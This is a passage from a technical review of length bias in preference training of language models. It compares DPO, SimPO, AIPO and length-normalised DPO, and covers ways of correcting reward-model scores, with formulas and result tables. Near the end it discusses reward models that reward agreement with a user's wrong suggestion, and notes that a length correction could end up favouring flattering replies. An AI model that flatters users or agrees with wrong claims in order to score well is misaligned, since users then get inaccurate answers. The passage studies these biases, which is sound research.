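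The lengths of the paired answers give little sign of that. Shen and colleagues report the average log-probability of the answers both in total and per token, and dividing the total by the per-token figure gives a rough estimate of length. By this estimate, the model's own chosen answers are 402 tokens long and its rejected answers 407, compared with 317 and 239 for UltraFeedback. A ratio of two averages is not an average length, so the true gap between the model's own answers could be some tens of tokens. But the pairs with the larger length gap led to the shorter answers, so the gap alone can't explain the difference between the two runs.

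Another possible explanation is that the model's own answers are closer to what it writes after training. Mistral-7B gave a typical token in its own answers a probability of about 76%, compared with 32% in UltraFeedback's chosen answers and 15% in the rejected ones. Changing the probability of text that the model would rarely write may barely affect its output. The same slight preference for length would then affect the output more when the pairs contain the model's own answers.

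A direct test would be to sample many answers from one model and build two datasets from them, one of similar pairs and one of dissimilar pairs, with matching prompts, average lengths, length gaps and score differences. If Shen and colleagues are right, training on the similar pairs should lengthen answers more. Deliberately mislabelling some of the dissimilar pairs would separately test the effect of unreliable ranking.

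Evidence on whether similar pairs are harmful is mixed. Huang and Goyal got better results from pairs with more text in common, as long as the scores still differed enough. *Olmo 3* reports that switching to newer, uniformly strong models to write the answers did not improve the average benchmark score (55.4, against 55.5 with the older data), and attributes this to a lack of contrast. Adding answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the strong models' answers had already raised the score from 35.2 to 47.5, and adding the weak models' answers lowered it to 44.4. Neither study isolated the effect of similarity on length.

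### SimPO: an average instead of a sum

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which is one proposed cause of verbosity. SimPO replaces it with the average log-probability per token under the policy, and uses no reference model:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

The margin γ is a constant that the developer sets. It keeps the loss fairly high until the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected answer's by more than γ.

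Without a reference model, summing token log-probabilities would put long answers at a large disadvantage. Suppose every token in E and A has a log-probability of −0.27, about the average for Mistral's own answers. E has about 650 tokens and A about 275, so the sums are −176 and −74. Training would have to raise E's probability enormously to put it ahead. Meng and colleagues argue that this pressure makes a model favour long, low-quality text. Averaging over tokens removes the disadvantage, because both answers then score −0.27.

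Removing length normalisation lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback's answers, and its average answer grew from 1,868 characters to 2,345. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on its own answers, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%. Its answers became slightly shorter on AlpacaEval 2, going from 2,193 characters to 2,067, but 26% longer on Arena-Hard.

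Later results cast doubt on how essential the averaging is. In *AlphaDPO* (2024), SimPO without averaging still had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in three of four settings. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a loss with summed log-probabilities did not make answers verbose, and argues that this challenges Meng and colleagues' explanation.

The next table gives Meng and colleagues' results for pairs of a model's own best and worst answers. It shows average lengths in characters, with length-controlled win rates in brackets.

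| Model and reward model | Before training | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, PairRM | 1,676 (17.1%) | 1,808 (26.8%) | 1,784 (27.3%) | 2,193 (32.1%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 1,920 (26.0%) | 1,883 (40.3%) | 1,854 (41.1%) | 1,825 (44.7%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 1,920 (26.0%) | 2,000 (48.2%) | 1,933 (48.0%) | 1,777 (53.7%) |

SimPO had the highest win rate in all three settings. It also produced the shortest answers on Llama, but on Mistral it lengthened them by 31%, four times as much as DPO did. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that SimPO gave shorter answers than DPO on Arena-Hard, with 796 tokens against 921 for one starting model and 505 against 533 for another.

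Averaging changes how much each token counts, but not which answer is labelled as chosen. If a reward model scores E above A only because E is longer, SimPO still trains the model to prefer E.

Averaging can even make it harder for the model to learn when to stop. In the pair E over A, each of E's tokens has a weight of 1/650 and each of A's has a weight of 1/275. If the loss includes the end-of-sequence token, training discourages stopping where A stops 2.4 times as strongly as it encourages stopping where E stops. When the chosen answer is the shorter one, the imbalance favours early stopping instead, so the overall effect depends on the mix of pairs.

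### SimPO over repeated rounds

Shen and colleagues used a larger model, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, for their experiments with repeated training rounds. In each round, the latest model generated new prompts and several answers to each, PairRM ranked the answers, and the model trained on 20,000 pairs. Losses that need a reference model used the model from the previous round.

SimPO's win rates rose quickly, but its answers became much longer than those from models trained with the other losses, including DPO. Shen and colleagues conclude that length normalisation alone does not suit repeated training on a model's own answers.

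The experiment can't show that normalisation itself failed, because SimPO also lacks a reference model, so nothing in its loss keeps the policy close to the previous round's model. Length-normalised DPO, which averages over tokens but keeps the reference model, would have helped separate the two causes, but the experiment did not include it. The experiment also covered only four SimPO settings, with β at 2 or 3 and γ at 0.5 or 1, whereas Meng and colleagues used a β of 10 and a γ of 3 for their best Llama-3 result.

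The starting model may also affect how much answers lengthen. When Shen and colleagues ran repeated rounds of plain DPO on several models, length growth was generally less of a problem in the stronger ones and was severe in two versions of Mistral-7B. SimPO lengthened answers on Mistral but not on Llama in Meng and colleagues' single round, so the result over repeated rounds may not hold for other model families.

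### Weighting pairs by the reference model's agreement

Shen and colleagues' own loss starts from ordinary DPO, rearranged so that the policy and the reference model each contribute one term. Leaving the prompt x out of the notation, these terms are

$$s_\theta = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}, \qquad s_{\text{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

and the DPO loss becomes

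$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The term s_ref is positive when the reference model gives the chosen answer more probability than the rejected one. Shen and colleagues treat this as agreement between the reference model and the reward model. They give it extra influence by multiplying s_ref by 1 + α:

$$L_{\alpha\text{-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)s_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

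They call this loss α-DPO, which is a different method from AlphaDPO. The weight on each pair in the gradient, again leaving out β, is

$$\sigma\big(\beta(s_{\text{ref}} - s_\theta + \alpha s_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

In the first step of a round, the policy and reference model are identical, so s_θ equals s_ref and the weight is σ(αβs_ref). This weight is above 0.5 when the reference model agrees with the label and below 0.5 when it disagrees.

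This also affects length, because the probability of an answer usually falls with every token. If every token again has a log-probability of −0.27, s_ref is about −101 for E over A and −20 for B over A. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.05, two of the values Shen and colleagues tried, the pairs start with weights of 0.38 and 0.47. The length-regularised loss with a penalty of 0.01 per token gives them weights of 0.02 and 0.32. At these settings, the agreement term therefore corrects for length much less strongly than the length-regularised loss.

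α-DPO can also be read as ordinary DPO with a sharper reference model, whose probabilities are the original ones raised to the power 1 + α and rescaled. In the example, sharpening makes E about 160 times less likely relative to A than before. The policy then starts from a reference that favours short answers, so moving it towards long ones requires stronger evidence from the pairs.

The agreement term does more than penalise length, however. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.47 between s_ref and the length gap, so the gap accounts for about 22% of the variation in s_ref. Much of the rest presumably reflects wording. If two answers are equally long, a length term has no effect, but α-DPO still gives the pair more weight if the reference model assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer.

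That extra information helps only if the reference model's probabilities correlate with quality. The reference model may assign a higher probability to a bland answer than to a better but unusual one, in which case α-DPO reduces the weight on a correct label. α-DPO could also strengthen formatting habits that the reference model already has, though Shen and colleagues did not measure format.

α-DPO also lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected answers. To counter this, they added a term that directly raises the average log-probability of the chosen answer:

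$$L_{\text{AIPO}} = L_{\alpha\text{-DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the new term. Adding the same term to ordinary DPO had little effect on performance, but adding it to α-DPO gave better results at the same answer length.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found that a few tokens account for much of this fall in probability. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the lowest one in a typical answer had fallen by about 10. To counter this, they add a penalty to length-normalised DPO to keep the combined per-token probability of the two answers close to its starting value. They also argue that no proposed cause of such problems, including similarity between the answers, explains them for every loss function, so Shen and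 colleagues' hypothesis is probably incomplete at best.

### Results at comparable lengths

Shen and colleagues plotted win rate against answer length across training rounds. At the same length, α-DPO had a higher win rate than the existing losses, and AIPO's was higher still. The paper also compares AIPO with published models that started from the same base and used PairRM, including SPPO, which also trains in repeated rounds, and SimPO, whose results come from Meng and colleagues' single round.

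| Starting model | Method | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SPPO | 2,066 | 38.8% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AIPO | 1,977 | 46.2% | 45.3% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO, one round | 1,825 | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Iterative DPO | 2,736 | 26.4% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
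| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SPPO | 2,163 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 21.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AIPO | 2,423 | 29.6% | 37.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO, one round | 2,193 | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |

On Llama, AIPO's answers were 4% shorter than SPPO's and its length-controlled win rate was 7.4 points higher, so length can't explain that lead. On Mistral, AIPO's answers were 12% longer than SPPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was only 1.1 points higher.

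A single round of SimPO came within 1.5 points of AIPO on Llama and beat it by 2.5 points on Mistral, with shorter answers both times. The results come from separate research groups that used different prompts and settings, but they suggest that AIPO's repeated rounds may add little quality on these two models.

Two choices may have worked against AIPO here. Shen and colleagues tuned its settings on Mistral-NeMo and reused them for the other models. They also picked the round with the highest win rate on Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length, so they may have passed over rounds with shorter answers.

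### Length-normalised DPO in later recipes

Some developers now use length-normalised DPO. If h(y) is the log ratio between policy and reference model for an answer y, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta\,\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|} \right)$$

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, point out that this is close to SimPO with a separate margin for each pair. The margin is larger when the reference model already favours the chosen answer. It resembles AIPO's agreement term but uses averages instead of totals, so it has no built-in preference for short answers.

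Averaging also changes the meaning of β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the scale of the rewards by multiplying the ordinary β by a typical answer length in tokens. For answers of 400 tokens, a β of 0.1 would become 40. Many recipes use 5, which for such answers corresponds to a β of 0.0125 in ordinary DPO and lets the policy move much further from the reference model. A comparison between length-normalised DPO at 5 and ordinary DPO at 0.1 therefore changes both the normalisation and the effective β.

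Meng and colleagues' results with this loss support Shen and colleagues' doubts about normalisation. Normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on UltraFeedback's answers, where the chosen ones tend to be longer, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-7B-Instruct's own answers, where chosen and rejected lengths were similar.

Ahrabian and colleagues found a clearer effect on length. They trained Phi-3 Medium for one round on an existing set of safety pairs and compared each loss at its best settings. Answers averaged 119.8 tokens with DPO. They were 16% shorter with length-normalised DPO and 23% shorter with SimPO, while quality scores were similar. The advantage shrank when the settings were less well chosen. Among the top quarter of settings, length-normalised DPO produced more of the longest answers than DPO did.

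The best-known recipe to use this loss is *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In an early test on UltraFeedback, length-normalised DPO reached an average benchmark score of 57.3, compared with 55.7 before preference training, 55.2 for DPO and at most 52.9 for SimPO. But 57.3 was the best result from six settings of the length-normalised loss, the worst of which scored 46.8, while DPO was tried with only one setting. Training for one pass through the data instead of three raised the length-normalised score from 53.4 to 57.3, and the only DPO run used three passes.

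*Tulu 3* does not contradict *AIPO*, because the conditions were different. In *Tulu 3*, other models wrote most of the answers in the final training pairs, training took a single round, and the comparison of losses covers benchmark scores but not answer lengths. Including some of the model's own answers did improve the average score, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' comparison.

Later work has kept the loss and often the value of β. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows the Tulu recommendation for Llama, Qwen, Apertus, OLMo 2 and SmolLM models, mostly with β at 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same value to train OLMo 2 on its official preference data, and *Limite 1B* uses it for its own model. These papers show that the loss is practical, but they do not test whether it prevents growth over repeated rounds.

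*Olmo 3* limited the length gap in its chat pairs, partly because larger models tend to write longer answers. This supports Shen and colleagues' view that the source of the answers matters, but the mechanism is different. When a large model's answer is paired with a small model's, the two can differ greatly in length. Mistral's own chosen and rejected answers were about equally long on average, yet training still made its answers longer.

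## Correcting the reward model before it scores the answers

Length normalisation and the agreement term change how a model learns from a pair, but they do not change which answer is labelled as better. A developer can instead correct the reward model, or its scores, before choosing the pairs. A fixed penalty per character is a crude correction because it assumes that the reward model gives longer answers higher scores and that every extra character adds the same amount. Both assumptions fail for some current reward models.

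### Removing a direction inside the reward model

*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models: three recent Skywork models, a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI-Llama-8B), and an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

When a reward model reads a prompt and an answer, its last hidden layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, and a final layer turns this into a score. The correction looks for a direction among the activations that separates verbose answers from concise ones, and removes it:

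1. Collect a concise and a verbose correct answer to each of many questions.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the activation h at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average activation of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.
4. For every new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p, then compute the score from what remains.

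The last step is

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

The factor w·p shows whether the reward model favours or penalises verbosity, and how strongly. Suppose w·p is −0.5, and p·h is 4 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. Verbosity then lowers the verbose answer's score by 2 points and the concise answer's by 0.5. The correction adds these points back, so the verbose answer gains 1.5 points relative to the concise one. If w·p were positive, the correction would subtract points instead. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which way the reward model is biased.

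The method needs access to the reward model's weights but no retraining. Its main risk is that p also captures other traits the verbose answers share, such as a more explanatory tone.

### Length bias can run in either direction

*One Bias After Another* measures length bias with school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tried each problem 100 times, and these attempts supplied a correct and an incorrect answer of similar length (averaging 171 and 184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct answer more verbosely, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

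| Reward model | Concise correct answer: before | After | Verbose correct answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The four newer models penalised verbose correct answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct answer was verbose. The correction restored 19 of those points and barely changed the results for concise answers. Skywork-Llama-8B's two-point gain was not statistically significant.

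DeBERTa had the opposite bias. With concise answers it did no better than guessing, so its 83.7% on verbose ones came from a preference for length rather than any ability to recognise a correct solution. The correction removed that preference, and accuracy on verbose answers fell by 37 points, which a developer who looked only at that figure would have taken for a failure.

The newer models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* suggests that the curation overcorrected. The test may overstate the problem, however, because a rewrite can introduce a mistake or make the result harder to find, which would partly justify a lower score.

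The direction of the bias also depends on the prompts. Among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.065 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.168 for DeBERTa, and −0.061 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. By the earlier formula, in groups of five answers whose lengths have a standard deviation of 500 characters, the chosen answer would average about 200 characters longer than the rejected one with DeBERTa and about 70 characters shorter with AllenAI-Llama-8B. A length penalty would therefore shrink the gap with DeBERTa but widen it with AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose chosen answers are already shorter.

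### Biases that resisted correction

The same procedure worked well for expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, the average drop was close to zero. Results were mixed for position bias, a preference for the first or last of several options. The correction greatly reduced this bias in DeBERTa but hardly changed it in some of the newer models.

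Agreement with the user was harder to correct. On BigBench questions that Skywork-Qwen-8B could otherwise judge correctly, the correction cut its rate of agreement with a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it otherwise got wrong, its rate of agreement with a correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. With AllenAI-Llama-8B on multiple-choice GSM8K questions, the correction raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. The direction that the correction removes apparently represents agreement in general, so removing it can't separate flattery from justified agreement.

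*One Bias After Another* also lists sensitivity to model style as resistant to correction. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned a higher probability than other language models did, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The evidence for resistance is weaker here, because the paper reports no attempt to remove this bias from the scores. In a separate test, removing one direction left a classifier almost unable to detect style, much as it did for length.

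### Estimating how the score depends on length

A developer without access to the reward model's weights can work from the scores alone. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on the answer's length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

They estimate b from a large set of scored answers. For any length, the method takes the answers closest to that length, fits a straight line to their scores, and reads off the line's value. Closer answers get more weight, and repeated fits reduce the influence of outliers. The result is a smooth curve, b̂, of the typical score at each length. The corrected difference between two answers is

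$$\hat{\Delta} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat{b}(|y_1|) - \hat{b}(|y_2|)\big]$$

Suppose the curve for the reward model in the running example rises at first and then levels off.

| Answer | Length (characters) | Original score | Typical score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 1,400 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 1,700 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
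| D | 2,100 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| E | 2,600 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Best-versus-worst selection now picks B over A, with a length gap of 300 characters instead of 1,500. A fixed penalty of 0.0005 per character gives the same pair, but it lowers E's score by 0.6 points relative to B's, while the curve lowers it by only 0.3.

On RewardBench, Huang and colleagues raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points by applying the curve on top of a fixed penalty. The curve alone cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The same approach can correct for format. A curve based on the number of headers, lists and bold phrases raised the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points.

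The corrected scores were also used to build pairs for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it each generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, scored the answers. Fitting the curve to about 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor. The corrected pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, compared with pairs built from the original scores.

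With the original FsfairX scores, DPO lowered Gemma's average on eight other benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3. Correcting the scores made this drop smaller. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character was also effective, so the gains do not depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

### One curve for all prompts

The method has a weakness: it fits one curve to answers from many prompts, although scores for different prompts are not comparable.

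Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length among answers to the same prompt, but are about 2 points higher on prompts whose answers average 2,500 characters than on prompts whose answers average 500. The fitted curve would then rise by 0.001 points per character. Subtracting the curve would create a bias towards short answers, and in the example group it would make E the rejected answer.

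*Reward Bias Substitution* gives evidence that something like this happens. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and each reward model picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt twice, once using its original scores and once using corrected ones. The win rates below compare the two sets of picks, so a correction that made no difference would have a win rate of 50%.

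| Reward model | Correlation with length: original | Direction removed | Curve subtracted | Length-controlled win rate: direction removed | Curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
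| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |

With all prompts pooled, the curve cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and all four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers. On GSM8K, they favoured longer ones, and the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

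Removing a direction did better on most measures. But AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had gained the most in the earlier GSM8K test, made worse picks on AlpacaEval even though its scores no longer depended much on length. The AlpacaEval test used a different direction, taken from the longest and shortest answers in each group. The comparison is not independent, because the paper shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*.

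If the curve can overcorrect like this, its success with DPO needs an explanation. The curve may work well when a reward model strongly favours long answers, as it did for DeBERTa, or overcorrection may help because DPO tends to lengthen answers anyway. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 for FsfairX, which points towards the second explanation, although they measured it on a different model's answers.

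A simple remedy would be to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. The search that Chen and colleagues used in DICE avoids the problem because it measures the length gap only between answers to the same prompt.

### Separate heads for length and quality

A developer training a new reward model can try to keep length from affecting its scores. In *Loose lips sink ships*, an early example, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small second model alongside the reward model to capture the effect of length, then discarded the small model before reinforcement learning. *ODIN* replaced the second model with a second head on the same network, a design that Zhang and colleagues later adapted for format.

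On human-ranked conversations from the OpenAssistant project, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But it was right on 82.4% of the pairs in which people chose the longer answer and only 45.4% of those in which they chose the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so the quality head must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model.

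The reward model can therefore still favor longer responses within pairs even when the correlation is near zero. The cause may be the same as with the fitted curve, because training measures the correlation over a batch of different prompts.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that discarding the length head goes too far, because some prompts call for a long answer. Their method, ALBM, keeps both heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

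$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

The combined score is q + pℓ, where q is the quality score, ℓ is the length score, and p is the weight for the prompt. Suppose response B has a quality score of 2.6 and a length score of 0.5, while response E has 2.4 and 1.0. With a weight of 0.2, B wins by 2.7 to 2.6. With a weight of 0.8, which might suit a request for a detailed explanation, E wins by 3.2 to 3.0.

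Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, then used each one to train Vicuna-7B with PPO. They divided the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral pairs. They used GPT-4o to compare each policy with the one trained on the ordinary reward model, and each comparison was a win, a loss or a tie.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Average answer length of policy (unit not given) | Policy's wins and losses |
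|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 | 37% and 28% |

The policy trained with ALBM wrote shorter answers than the ordinary policy and still won more comparisons than it lost, so a judge's preference for length can't explain its lead. That preference could explain part of ALBM's advantage over ODIN, whose policy wrote even shorter answers.

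The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by judging what each prompt needed. A pair can therefore count as length-sensitive only because an annotator was swayed by length. ALBM's prompt head learns from the same labels, so if annotators favor long answers on some topics without good reason, it will learn to give length more weight on those topics.

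### Whether the length-related part is error

Most of these corrections assume that the part of a score that varies with length is an error. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the expected difference in true quality between answers of any two lengths is zero.

Like the fitted penalty in DICE, such a correction removes credit for any real quality that rises with length. Suppose the score rises by 0.0006 points per character, and 0.0002 of this reflects better content. E is 1,500 characters longer than A, so subtracting the whole slope lowers E's score relative to A's by 0.3 points too much.

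The fall in accuracy with ODIN on WebGPT suggests this is a real risk. This evidence is not conclusive, because people may favour length for bad reasons, and Ferrara and colleagues' proof means that the labels alone are not enough to answer the question.

This difficulty doesn't arise with mathematics problems, because their answers can be checked. When *One Bias After Another* removed the length direction and used the reward models to pick from 64 answers to each GSM8K problem, the accuracy of the four newer models' picks changed by no more than 0.2 points. The length-related part of the score therefore had almost no bearing on correctness in that test. The result can't be extended to requests for advice or explanation, where a longer answer may include something the reader needs.

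The best correction strength also seems to depend on the prompts. Huang and colleagues' method lets the developer multiply the curve by a constant. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the best constant on RewardBench was about 1.4, so accuracy was highest when the correction removed more than the estimated effect of length. Combining the curve with a fixed penalty worked best on RewardBench, but it was less effective than the curve alone when reward models ranked language models on AlpacaEval.

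Length can also vary with other traits that matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 replies from eight models to people describing personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A correction that favours shorter answers could also favour flattery, though the analysis shows only an association.

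### Which corrections reached a trained policy

Only Huang and colleagues tested their correction in the pipeline examined here, with best-versus-worst pairs and DPO. The other papers that trained a policy used reinforcement learning. In *ODIN*, policies were trained with PPO or a related method, ReMax. At the same answer length, those trained with the corrected reward model had higher win rates than those trained with an ordinary one. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN-trained policies' answers.

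*One Bias After Another* did not train a policy, so its tests with 64 answers can't show how answer length would change once a model learns from the reward model's choices. The tests do go further than measuring accuracy on fixed pairs, because the reward model has to choose among a language model's own answers, but that language model has only 1 billion parameters.

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs only partly predicts how well a policy trained with it will do. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with the performance of PPO-trained policies. The paper also proves that the same correction can improve one policy and harm another even when every measurement on a fixed set of answers is the same. The two cases differ only in the reference model, which determines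 what kinds of answers training can easily reach.

The paper also reviewed 30 studies of such corrections. Thirteen had not measured the effect on a policy's answers, and none had checked whether the policy became more confident, as the Llama model in the GRPO experiment did under a length penalty. Removing the length and uncertainty directions together might prevent that side effect. In *One Bias After Another*, removing these and other directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, but the effect on a trained policy is unknown.
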